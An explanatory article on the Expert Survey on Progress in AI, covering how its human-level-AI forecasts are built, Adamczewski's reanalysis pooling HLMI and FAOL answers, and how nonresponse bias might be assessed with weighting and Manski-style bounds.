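# Reanalysing expert surveys on AI progress: nonresponse, aggregation and uncertainty

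## What the surveys ask and what a reanalysis does

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of published forecasts about artificial intelligence. The organisers write to people who work in the field to ask when machines will be able to do particular things, then turn the replies into a forecast such as "a 50% chance by 2047". One series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run with academic co-authors since 2016.

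Analysts make many decisions when they turn survey replies into a date, and most readers never see them. AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers, so anyone can make those decisions differently and see how the date changes. In December 2024, Tom Adamczewski, who builds software for constructing probability distributions, did this with the answers from the 2023 survey. The original analysts had reported 2047 for one version of the question about human-level AI and 2116 for another. Adamczewski combined the two versions and got 2073.

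### Who took part

AI Impacts recruits respondents by invitation. It picks leading publication venues, collects the names of everyone who published there in the previous year, and emails the authors whose addresses it can find. In 2022 it wrote to only a random half of the authors because it was sharing the list with another survey team.

| Round | Authors contacted | Venues | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
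| 2016 | 1,634 | NIPS, ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS), ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |

The figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). All the venues are conferences except JMLR, a journal. About 1,600 of the emails sent for the 2023 survey bounced, and 15% of the people with working addresses replied. Anyone who answered at least one question counts as a respondent. Katja Grace, who has led every round, ran a fourth in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey, Grace still described the results of that round as "coming soon".

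No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. To keep the survey short (the organisers estimated a median of 16 minutes in 2023), the software shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. The 2023 survey covered 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and each person was asked about four of them, which gave around 250 estimates per task. So when a question has few answers, that is mostly because few people were asked it, rather than because people declined to answer.

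The survey also works as an experiment because it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. If two groups give very different answers to two versions, the likely cause is the wording rather than differences between the people in each group.

### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The headline dates come from two questions. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the later rounds use the same wording. The second is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that machines can do them without human help "better and more cheaply than human workers".

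Under both definitions, respondents should ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning they should give the date when machines could do the work, even if employers, unions or regulators keep people in the job for decades afterwards.

Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although by definition it should come no later, or not much later. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would seem able to do the surgeon's job and every other job. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the main paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ so much.

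The HLMI and FAOL questions are framed differently. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who get the FAOL question first estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, so they already have a hard case in mind when they reach FAOL itself. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

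### Probability, odds and the cumulative curve

A probability is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Odds carry the same information as a ratio: the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not,

odds = p / (1 − p).

A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, and 90% is 9 to 1. The two scales diverge near 0% and 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but raises the odds about tenfold, from 99 to 1 up to 999 to 1. Researchers who combine forecasts disagree about whether to treat such a step as tiny or enormous.

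A forecast about *when* something will happen needs more than one probability. If T is the year in which HLMI arrives, the natural object is the function

F(t) = the probability that T is no later than t.

F is called the cumulative distribution function (CDF), or more plainly the cumulative curve. It can never fall over time, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. It may level off below 100% for someone who thinks the milestone might never be reached.

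Percentiles can describe either a single forecast or a group of respondents. The 20th percentile of a *forecast* is the year at which its cumulative curve reaches 20%. The 20th percentile of the *respondents* is the answer a fifth of the way up when everyone's answers to one question are sorted from lowest to highest. The 50th percentile is the median in both senses. Much confusion about these surveys comes from mixing up the two, because "the median year" can mean the year at which a single curve reaches 50% or the answer of the middle respondent.

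### One respondent, two formats

Each survey respondent enters three numbers rather than drawing a curve, and is randomly assigned to one of two question formats. Half get fixed-probabilities questions, which give a probability and ask how many years it will take to reach it. The other half get fixed-years questions, which give a number of years and ask for the probability. Respondents keep the same format throughout to avoid confusion.

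Take an invented researcher, Mira, who fills in the HLMI question in October 2023.

| Format | The form asks for | Mira types | Points on Mira's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 6, 20, 60 | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2043, 90% by 2083 |
| Fixed years | the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 22%, 50%, 77% | 22% by 2033, 50% by 2043, 77% by 2063 |

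In the actual survey, Mira would see only one of these rows. But a single smooth rising curve passes through all the points in both, so an analyst would recover the same beliefs from either. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the two formats sample different points on one curve and are otherwise "logically equivalent", but added that their respondents do not treat them as equivalent. In every round, people given the fixed-years form have made later forecasts.

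(For FAOL, the occupations and the narrow tasks, the fixed-years form names 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 in the HLMI question is an old mistake, which the organisers have kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

### From the answers to a headline

Getting from a survey's mailing list to the date a newspaper reports takes six steps, and the analyst could have done each one differently.

1. Invite. The organisers choose a population and write to it.
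2. Clean the answers. Grace and colleagues throw out replies that contradict themselves, such as a probability that falls as the years pass, and repair obvious slips. If someone types 2033 where the form wants a number of years, they change it to 10.
3. Fit a curve to each respondent. Three points leave most of the curve open. The ESPAI analysts use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and that two numbers pin down, and pick the member that comes closest to the three points. Mira now has a probability for 2050, roughly 60%, that Mira never typed.
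4. Combine the curves. At each year the analysts average everybody's probabilities. If Mira's curve stands at 60% in 2050 and a colleague's at 20%, the average of the two is 40%. The averages, joined up, form the aggregate forecast.
5. Attach an interval. The analysts redraw the respondents at random thousands of times, recompute the average each time and record how much it moves. This measures the luck of the draw in who ended up in the sample. It does not measure how far respondents disagree.
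6. Choose a headline. Someone reduces the curve to a date or two.

From the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported an aggregate forecast that gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the corresponding dates are 2037 and 2116. These forecasts reflect what respondents thought in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and should not be read as the opinion of AI researchers today.

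The average of 1,714 fitted curves reaches 50 percent in 2047. That year is easily mistaken for a typical respondent's answer, but it could in principle be one that hardly anyone would have named. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a recent review of the field, describes it as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability", which encourages the mistake because nobody took a median across respondents to get it.

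Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey tend to report the one for HLMI and omit the one for FAOL, although both were headline findings and the dates are 69 years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. The sample is small and comes from two pages of search results, but it clearly leans towards HLMI.

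### Reanalysis and replication

A replication collects new answers. The 2022 survey was close to a replication of the 2016 one, since it asked a new set of authors from the same two conferences almost the same questions. If a replication produces a different forecast date, the samples may differ by chance or people may have changed their minds since the first survey, and the date alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

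A reanalysis keeps the survey answers fixed and changes the analyst's choices, so any change in the date comes from steps 2 to 6 above. This isolates how much a headline result depends on method. However, a reanalysis cannot recover the views of people who never replied, or undo the effect of a badly worded question on those who did.

Adamczewski worked from the 2023 answers while the results were still a preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024); the journal version of October 2025 keeps the original method. The reanalysis makes four changes:

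- It shows the spread of opinion, by shading the band that holds the central half of respondents' curves. Earlier charts showed a random handful of individual curves.
- It pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into one forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations".
- It takes the median of respondents' probabilities at each year in place of the mean.
- It replaces the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points.

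Adamczewski is unusually frank about how much to trust each change. Confidence that it improves on the earlier analysis is "very high" for showing the spread, "high" for the flexible curves, "moderate" for the pooling and "very low" for the median, which Adamczewski prefers mainly for a mathematical convenience. Here is the result beside the earlier curves, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
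|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier here than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

In the right-hand column, Adamczewski's pooled curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than both of the older curves, which reach it in 2110 and 2843. Pooling the two sets of answers can't explain this by itself, because averaging them as before would give a curve between the older two. The flexible curves barely move the aggregate, so the earlier date must come from taking the median instead of averaging. This is the change with the least confidence behind it, and it has a large effect on the far end of the forecast.

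Adamczewski would rather people did not quote 2073 at all, and recommends a short summary that gives two points on the curve: unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. A fuller version adds the very large disagreement among respondents. For 2048, a quarter of their curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%.

The code may matter as much as the new numbers. Earlier analysts used a set of notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski rewrote the analysis in Python and published it as *espai*, under the username tadamcz. AI Impacts plans to use it for future rounds. Users can change the question, the format, the family of curves, the rule for fitting them and the method of combining them, then redraw the forecast. The mathematics of the flexible curves is proprietary, and the code calls a paid service to fit them. The repository includes every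 fitted curve from the 2023 data, so others can reproduce those results, but anyone with new survey answers would need the service or a different family of curves.

### Respondents, the field and the future

A sentence like "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047" combines claims about three different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

A reanalysis bears directly on what the respondents believed, because fitting and combining their answers is an attempt to state the beliefs of 2,778 people. The resulting estimates are still partly constructed. No respondent gave a probability for 2048 as such, and respondents who would have answered quite differently on the other form of the question may not have had a settled belief.

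Another question is what the field as a whole believes. How well a survey answers it depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who did not, and whether authors at six venues resemble AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues raised the second concern about their own 2016 sample, which came only from machine-learning conferences, and they partly addressed it in 2023 by widening the list to six venues. Fitting a better curve or using a better average does not address either concern.

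Even a perfect record of what every AI researcher thought in October 2023 could still be a bad forecast. Grace and colleagues warn that experts' predictions are no "reliable guide to objective truth", partly because their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and in the *FAQ* Grace calls the results "rough estimates". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) but still expected progress to be too slow. Accuracy over 18 months is only limited evidence about the accuracy of a date in the 2040s. But if the ESPAI respondents also underestimated the pace of progress, their dates are too late, and reanalysing their answers would not reveal the error.

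## Do the people who did not answer think differently?

In 2023, about 15,700 AI researchers with working email addresses on the ESPAI mailing list did not answer the survey. Anyone who cites the survey for what "AI researchers" expect is using the 2,778 who did answer to represent them. The low response rate skews the forecast only if the kinds of researchers who are more likely to answer also expect different dates from the rest. If busy professors ignore the survey but would have given the same dates as everyone else, their absence doesn't change the forecast.

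Nonresponse bias is the difference between the respondents' average answer and the average that all the invited people would have given. Nobody can measure it directly here because the nonrespondents' answers are unknown, so survey teams have looked for indirect signs of it.

### Getting people to answer

Response rates in this field have been falling. The ESPAI had a response rate of 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 20% response rate for a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences that the early ESPAI rounds used.

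In October 2023 Grace and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether payment raises the response rate. They offered 5% of their addresses $50, or the same sum for charity, and invited another 5% without a reward. They report that the paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, without giving either figure, and they then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. Payment helps reduce bias because someone who answers for $50 doesn't need to care about the subject. The pilot could also have tested for bias by comparing the two groups' forecasts. If the money brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the email, a difference would hint at how reluctant people differ from keen ones. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison, and with about 1,000 addresses in each group the result would have been rough.

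They also kept the invitation vague. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts describes an informal 2022 trial in which Katja Grace sent batches of invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. Each combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace was changing other parts of the email at the same time, so the trial could only have detected a large effect.

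The vagueness matters because nearly all the non-respondents dropped out before seeing a question. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them left without answering anything. They made up about 3% of the non-respondents. The other 97% never opened the survey, so the questions can't have put them off, although some may have remembered an earlier round or recognised the names.

### Comparing the two groups

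After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. About one in ten authors whose work had been cited 1,000 times or more responded, which was 69% of the overall response rate. For people in Asia, the response rate was 84% of the overall rate.

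Most of these traits don't seem to be linked to different forecast dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between HLMI forecasts and either citations or time in the field. Women gave less extreme answers about how good or bad HLMI would be, but that question isn't about timing, and women were only about a tenth of either group. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. People with first degrees from Asia were also somewhat less likely to answer, so if everyone had answered, the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier.

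The comparison by citations found no significant link, but it splits about 230 people into four groups, and their answers vary so widely that a gap of several years between groups could easily go undetected. The regional comparison is based on about 1,600 people.

The 2016 check gave much the same result. Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). Grace and colleagues called the differences small, but their figures don't really support that, because chance would rarely produce gaps that wide. Their regression of HLMI dates on respondents' traits offers a better defence of the 2016 sample. Citations, seniority and gender did not predict the dates. Region did, but it barely differed between respondents and non-respondents.

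In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared all 524 of their respondents with 446 non-respondents, then used a regression to predict who would respond from all the traits at once. PhD students made up 33% of respondents and only 20% of non-respondents, but they also work at universities and haven't had time to collect many citations. Once the regression accounted for the other traits, being a student no longer predicted who responded. Researchers with a university job and those with a low h-index were still more likely to respond (a researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each). Neither citations nor type of workplace predicted HLMI dates in that survey. Respondents with a first degree from Asia again gave earlier dates, though Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their links between traits and dates would remain statistically significant after a correction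 for the number of traits they tried.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| People compared (answered / did not) | 406 / 399 | 524 / 446 | 369 / 589 |
| Women | 5% v 10% | about 9% v 11% | 66% as common among respondents |
| Seniority | 8.6 v 11.1 years in field | h-index 14 v 20 | 1,000+ citations: 69% of base rate |
| Workplace | no comparison | university: 80% v 68% | industry: 61% as common among respondents |
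| Asia | 31% v 34% | 39% v 43% | 84% of base rate |

(In the 2016 and 2019 columns, the respondents' figure comes first.)

The three checks agree fairly well. Junior academics responded more often than senior people, and researchers in Asia were slightly underrepresented each time, although in 2016 and 2019 that shortfall was small enough that it could have been chance. But the checks cover only traits that can be found online, and two researchers of the same age in the same kind of job can disagree by a century about when HLMI will arrive. If researchers who dismiss the whole subject are also less likely to respond, a demographic comparison will not show it.

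Zhang and colleagues' data contain one comparison that gets closer to opinions, though they made it for another purpose. In 2019 they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Only 84 replied, and 49 of those gave HLMI forecasts that could be matched with their old ones. Because everyone's 2016 answers are available, these 49 can be compared with the full sample. Their combined 2016 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, while the same method gives 2058 for the whole sample. So the people who did not reply in 2019 had, if anything, expected HLMI slightly sooner than those who did. With only 49 people, a four-year difference could easily be chance, and everyone in the comparison had been willing to answer at least once. Still, it compares actual forecasts, and it shows no sign that the people who did not reply were more sceptical.

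People who had already taken one such survey were only slightly more likely to take the next than people who had not (24% against 20%). If researchers divided neatly into those who like these surveys and those who dislike them, the gap should be much wider. Some of the addresses had probably stopped working in three years, and some people may have felt that once was enough, but a lot of nonresponse still seems to come from people being busy that week.

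### Asking the refusers

Some people decline a survey because they object to it. For the 2012 and 2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued for decades that AI research was failing. The invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Dreyfus wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time.

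This is the pattern that should worry survey analysts, because the view that leads someone to refuse would also shape their answer. Dreyfus would presumably have given a very late date for human-level AI or ticked the box marked "never".

To find out how common such cases were, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and urged each of them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors gave a median date for human-level AI 25 years earlier than their group's. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median, but earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had pulled up. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the results did not support the idea that non-respondents expect later dates, but added that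 the sample was too small for a confident judgment. Even this conclusion may be too generous, because the other 25 did not respond to a personal appeal, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view of the questionnaire would be among them.

In 2024 the ESPAI team's emails included a link for people who wanted to explain why they were declining. According to AI Impacts, 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands. Two of the 12 gave reasons related to their views: one was about advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other was about long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers can't show how common such reasons are, but their answers do show that people with different views can decline because of those views. Someone who expects HLMI soon might be as likely to refuse as someone who thinks it will never arrive.

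### The argument from interest

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, compared with 8% in 2016. Grace and colleagues cite this in response to the common suspicion that the survey attracts enthusiasts for superintelligent machines. They take it to count against the idea that a large proportion of respondents have an ideological stake in the subject.

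That's reasonable as a claim about the sample. Dropping all of those enthusiasts would change the average probability for any given year by less than eight percentage points, whatever their views. But the figure can't show whether enthusiasts were more likely to answer, because nobody knows how common they are among the people who didn't.

The published figure, that 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the question, is compatible with strong selection on interest, no selection, or selection in the opposite direction. If 1% of non-respondents had also thought a great deal about it, that would be about 160 people, against about 210 among the respondents. More than half of all the enthusiasts on the mailing list would then have answered, compared with 14% of everybody else, which is a very strong selection effect. If the share among non-respondents was also 7.6%, there was no selection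 on interest. If it was 15%, enthusiasts were underrepresented in the survey.

It also covers only the top box. In 2016, another 31% said they had thought about HLMI timing "a lot". The 2023 survey had a parallel question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, where "a lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views. In that survey, 1,113 people chose that box or the one above it, so many respondents already had opinions. A weak selection effect in a group that size could change the forecast more than a strong one among the 7.6%.

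AI Impacts makes a better version of the argument using respondents who had thought about social impacts only "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as the full sample's. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so enthusiasts can't be producing that 5%. This evidence is about risk, though, and the published breakdowns of HLMI dates don't include one by how much respondents had thought about social impacts. Two groups with rather different views could also both answer 5%, because it is a natural round number for "unlikely, but I don't really know".

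### Whom to invite

All of this takes the mailing list as given. Change the list and the forecast can move even if everyone on it replies.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and one consisted of people who had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. That group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The philosophy conference gave 2048, while members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most cited authors both gave 2050. (The question set a lower bar than the ESPAI does: machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.)

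The groups also answered at very different rates, with 65% of the AGI attendees taking part against 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI meetings, and they think that being known to the people they wrote to explains part of the difference. The AGI group received 20% of the invitations but, because of its higher response rate, supplied 42% of the answers. The median date for all respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI group's and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's.

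Other surveys show a similar pattern. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague that incorporated the annual AGI meeting. The Prague attendees gave earlier dates for every level of automation in the survey and were more certain of them. Müller and Bostrom also describe two older polls. In one, 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference put even odds on AI doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. In the other, taken at a 2006 gathering of prominent AI researchers at Dartmouth College, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The two polls' questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast between the answers is clear.

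People go to a conference on human-level AI partly because they think such AI is close enough to be worth their time. Recruiting survey respondents there therefore selects them partly by their answer to the survey's main question. This doesn't make them wrong, and they may have good reasons for their view.

The ESPAI writes to everyone who published at certain general venues, which avoids that problem and doesn't rely on the organisers to judge who counts as an expert. It still leaves out people who don't publish, and people who choose a career in AI research may be more hopeful about AI than other scientists are. There is a little more evidence on how much the exact choice of field matters. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a survey by Toby Walsh that used an almost identical question. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2057 for the machine-learning authors, 2061 for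 Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists. Adding four more venues in 2023 hardly changed the HLMI date either.

### The quarrel over 15%

When Grace (2024) announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly objected that a survey with a 15% response rate is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%, and the *BMJ* for more than 65%. lilly suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI might well have ignored the email, and that those who answered were probably younger, less well paid and more familiar with earlier rounds. lilly estimated that the rewards cost about $138,000, and wondered whether it would be better to offer a random sample of 4,000 people a much larger reward, such as $100 each, which might cost less and raise the response rate.

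The organisers defend the 15% response rate as normal. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys mailed to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. AI Impacts adds that a similar survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a 4% response rate. On the $100, Grace replied that the team had tried it the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

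The comparison with other surveys is the weakest part of the defence. It shows that the ESPAI team ran its survey competently, but if large email surveys usually get a 10% response rate, they may all be biased. The journals' thresholds are little help in judging bias either. Even with a 65% response rate, a survey can be badly misleading if the missing third stayed away because of their views, whereas 15% can be enough for accurate results if the rest were merely busy.

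About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the same thread, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that worried people would have to be about three times as likely to answer as unworried ones for the true share among all the invited researchers to be only 20%. The measured differences in response rate, between academia and industry or between junior and senior authors, were closer to 1.5 times. The true share would be around 30% if worried people were 1.5 times as likely to answer, or around 50% if unworried people were. Christiano thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, given how little the invitation revealed.

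That last step is a judgment, and lilly did not accept it. lilly's impression that most computer scientists are unworried came from conversations with two professors, a much smaller sample with its own selection problems. On the dates, at least, the evidence favours Christiano: most traits that predict nonresponse don't predict forecasts, adjusting for the one that does would make the date earlier, and the people who dropped out between 2016 and 2019 had not given late forecasts. Joshua Blake, another commenter, noted that the organisers had not adjusted the results for the differences they had found, for instance by weighting, though he expected the effect to be small.

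## Correcting for nonresponse with weights and bounds

Statisticians have several ways to make the kind of adjustment Joshua Blake had in mind, and to work out how wrong an unadjusted average could be. Grace and colleagues apply no weights or bounds. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" in their 2019 survey, and the method they describe for their forecast has no weighting step. Adamczewski's four changes all concern the answers people gave. Anyone who wants to correct the ESPAI has to work from published summary figures, which can illustrate the methods but can't produce a better forecast.

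### From a gap to a bias

Suppose a share r of the people invited answer a question. Call their average answer m₁, and call the average that everyone else would have given m₀. Everyone invited belongs to one group or the other, so

true mean = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀.

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the nonresponse bias:

m₁ − true mean = (1 − r) × (m₁ − m₀).

Suppose respondents give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047 and nonrespondents would have given it 40%. At a response rate of 15%, the true mean is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%. The bias is 8.5 percentage points, or 85% of the gap between the groups. At the 60% response rate that *JAMA* asks for, the same gap would produce a bias of 4 points.

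The ESPAI's aggregate forecast is a plain average of probabilities at each year, so this identity applies at every year on the curve. It doesn't apply to dates, so an analyst has to use the curve to convert 8.5 points into years. If the non-respondents are ten points lower, the full population reaches 50% only when the respondents' curve reaches 58.5%. That curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and it flattens over time, so it must reach 58.5% between 2052 and 2065. If the non-respondents are ten points higher, the date moves less, to the early 2040s, because the curve is steeper there.

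People who start the survey but skip the question also count as missing. This hardly matters in the 2023 ESPAI, where on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. It mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, where only 296 of the 524 respondents gave usable forecasts. Those 296 were 11% of the authors contacted.

### Weighting

An analyst who knows which groups are under-represented can give their respondents more weight. If one in eight people invited from a group responded, each respondent stands for eight invited people and gets a weight of eight. In general, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of responding. Dividing a group's share of the people invited by its share of the respondents gives the same weights, apart from a constant that cancels out.

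Region is the natural trait to try on the 2023 data because it alone seems to predict both response and HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues break down 1,609 HLMI forecasts by where the respondent took a first degree, and 624 (39%) came from people educated in Asia. People in Asia responded at 0.84 times the overall rate. If both figures applied to the same group, people educated in Asia would make up 39% ÷ 0.84 = 46% of everyone invited.

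| First degree | Share of respondents | Share of people invited | Response rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 39% | 46% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Elsewhere | 61% | 54% | 17.1% | 5.9 |

Weighting raises the share of respondents educated in Asia by about 7 percentage points. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the date moves earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or a little under ten months. The headline year would change from 2047 to 2046.

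The calculation is rough for two reasons. The 11-year difference is between people who studied in Asia and people who studied elsewhere, while the 0.84 is for people who are in Asia now, and many researchers studied in Asia and then moved away. Averaging the two groups' dates is also only approximate. The proper method is to average their curves with the new weights and find when the result reaches 50%. Still, if people educated in Asia had responded at only 0.7 times the overall rate, the same arithmetic would give a shift of less than two years.

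Region may matter more for the panel that Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019. Only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, against 29% of those who didn't. In 2016, too, respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America. The shortage of people educated in Asia could partly explain why the panel's old forecast was four years later than the full sample's.

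Weighting can fail because it assumes that, within each group, people's views don't affect whether they respond. For example, giving more weight to respondents educated in Asia amplifies only the views of those who answered. If the sceptics in that group didn't respond, the weighted average still leaves them out.

Survey teams rarely find out whether their weights worked, because they never learn the missing answers. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception. In spring 2020 Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults to take a survey about work during the first Covid lockdown. It could also look up everyone's earnings and jobs in official registers, including those of people who never replied. About 47% of those invited online completed the survey. Among participants offered the best reward, 58% had a job after the lockdown, nearly the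 same as the 57% of the whole population who had one before it. Anyone relying on the survey would have concluded that employment had barely changed, when it had fallen by 7 points.

Dutz and colleagues then weighted the participants by age, gender, immigration status and years of schooling. This often increased the error. Among the same best-rewarded participants, the survey overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 after it. More elaborate methods, including machine-learning ones, did no better. Weights might work better for AI forecasts, which are very different from Norwegian job losses, but they could also make the estimates worse.

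### Bounds

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, starts by assuming nothing about the people who didn't answer. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to HLMI having extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Only 15% of the people invited responded, so if no non-respondent shares that view, the true figure is 15% of 38%, or about 6%. If every non-respondent shares it, the true figure is 85 points higher, about 91%. These are worst-case bounds, and without further assumptions any figure between them is consistent with the data.

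The width of the range always equals the share of people who didn't respond. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow it if the response rate stayed at 15%. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the method to a *New York Times* poll of 1,532 American voters with a response rate of about 1.4%. The usual calculation gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the voters who didn't respond, Dominitz and Manski get 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The method is more useful when few people are missing. Manski (2016) got much tighter bounds on official American employment figures, for which only about 5% of the answers were missing.

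The problem is worse for dates. If fewer than half of the people responded, the median of everybody's answers could lie anywhere, because the non-respondents could all have said "next year" or all have said "never". Manski gave the general rule in 1994, and the lecture slides *Partial Identification* restate it. With an 80% response rate, the population's median must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the respondents' answers. With a 15% response rate, it has no bounds. The year in which the average curve reaches 50% has no bounds either, because the 85% who didn't respond could have said 0% or 100% for any year.

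The extremes of the bounds are implausible because reaching them would require all 15,700 non-respondents to agree on a subject that divides the 2,778 respondents. Dominitz and Manski therefore let the analyst assume a limit on the difference between the two groups' averages. If that difference is at most d points, the true mean is within (1 − r) × d points of the respondents' average, where r is the response rate.

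| Assumed limit on the gap | Share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome | Average chance of HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6% to 91% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| 20 points | 21% to 55% | 33% to 67% |
| 10 points | 29.5% to 46.5% | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| 5 points | 34% to 42% | 46% to 54% |
| No gap | 38% | 50% |

Paul Christiano's range of roughly 30% to 50% for the share of worried researchers is close to the row for a ten-point limit.

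The limit can also be one-sided. For the *New York Times* poll, Dominitz and Manski suppose that supporters of the trailing candidate, Joe Biden, were less likely to respond, so that Trump's support was zero to ten points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. The estimate for Trump falls to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1, which eliminates his lead. Someone who suspects that the ESPAI attracts enthusiasts could similarly assume that non-respondents would give HLMI a chance zero to ten points lower than respondents did. The average chance of HLMI by 2047 would then be between 41.5% and 50%.

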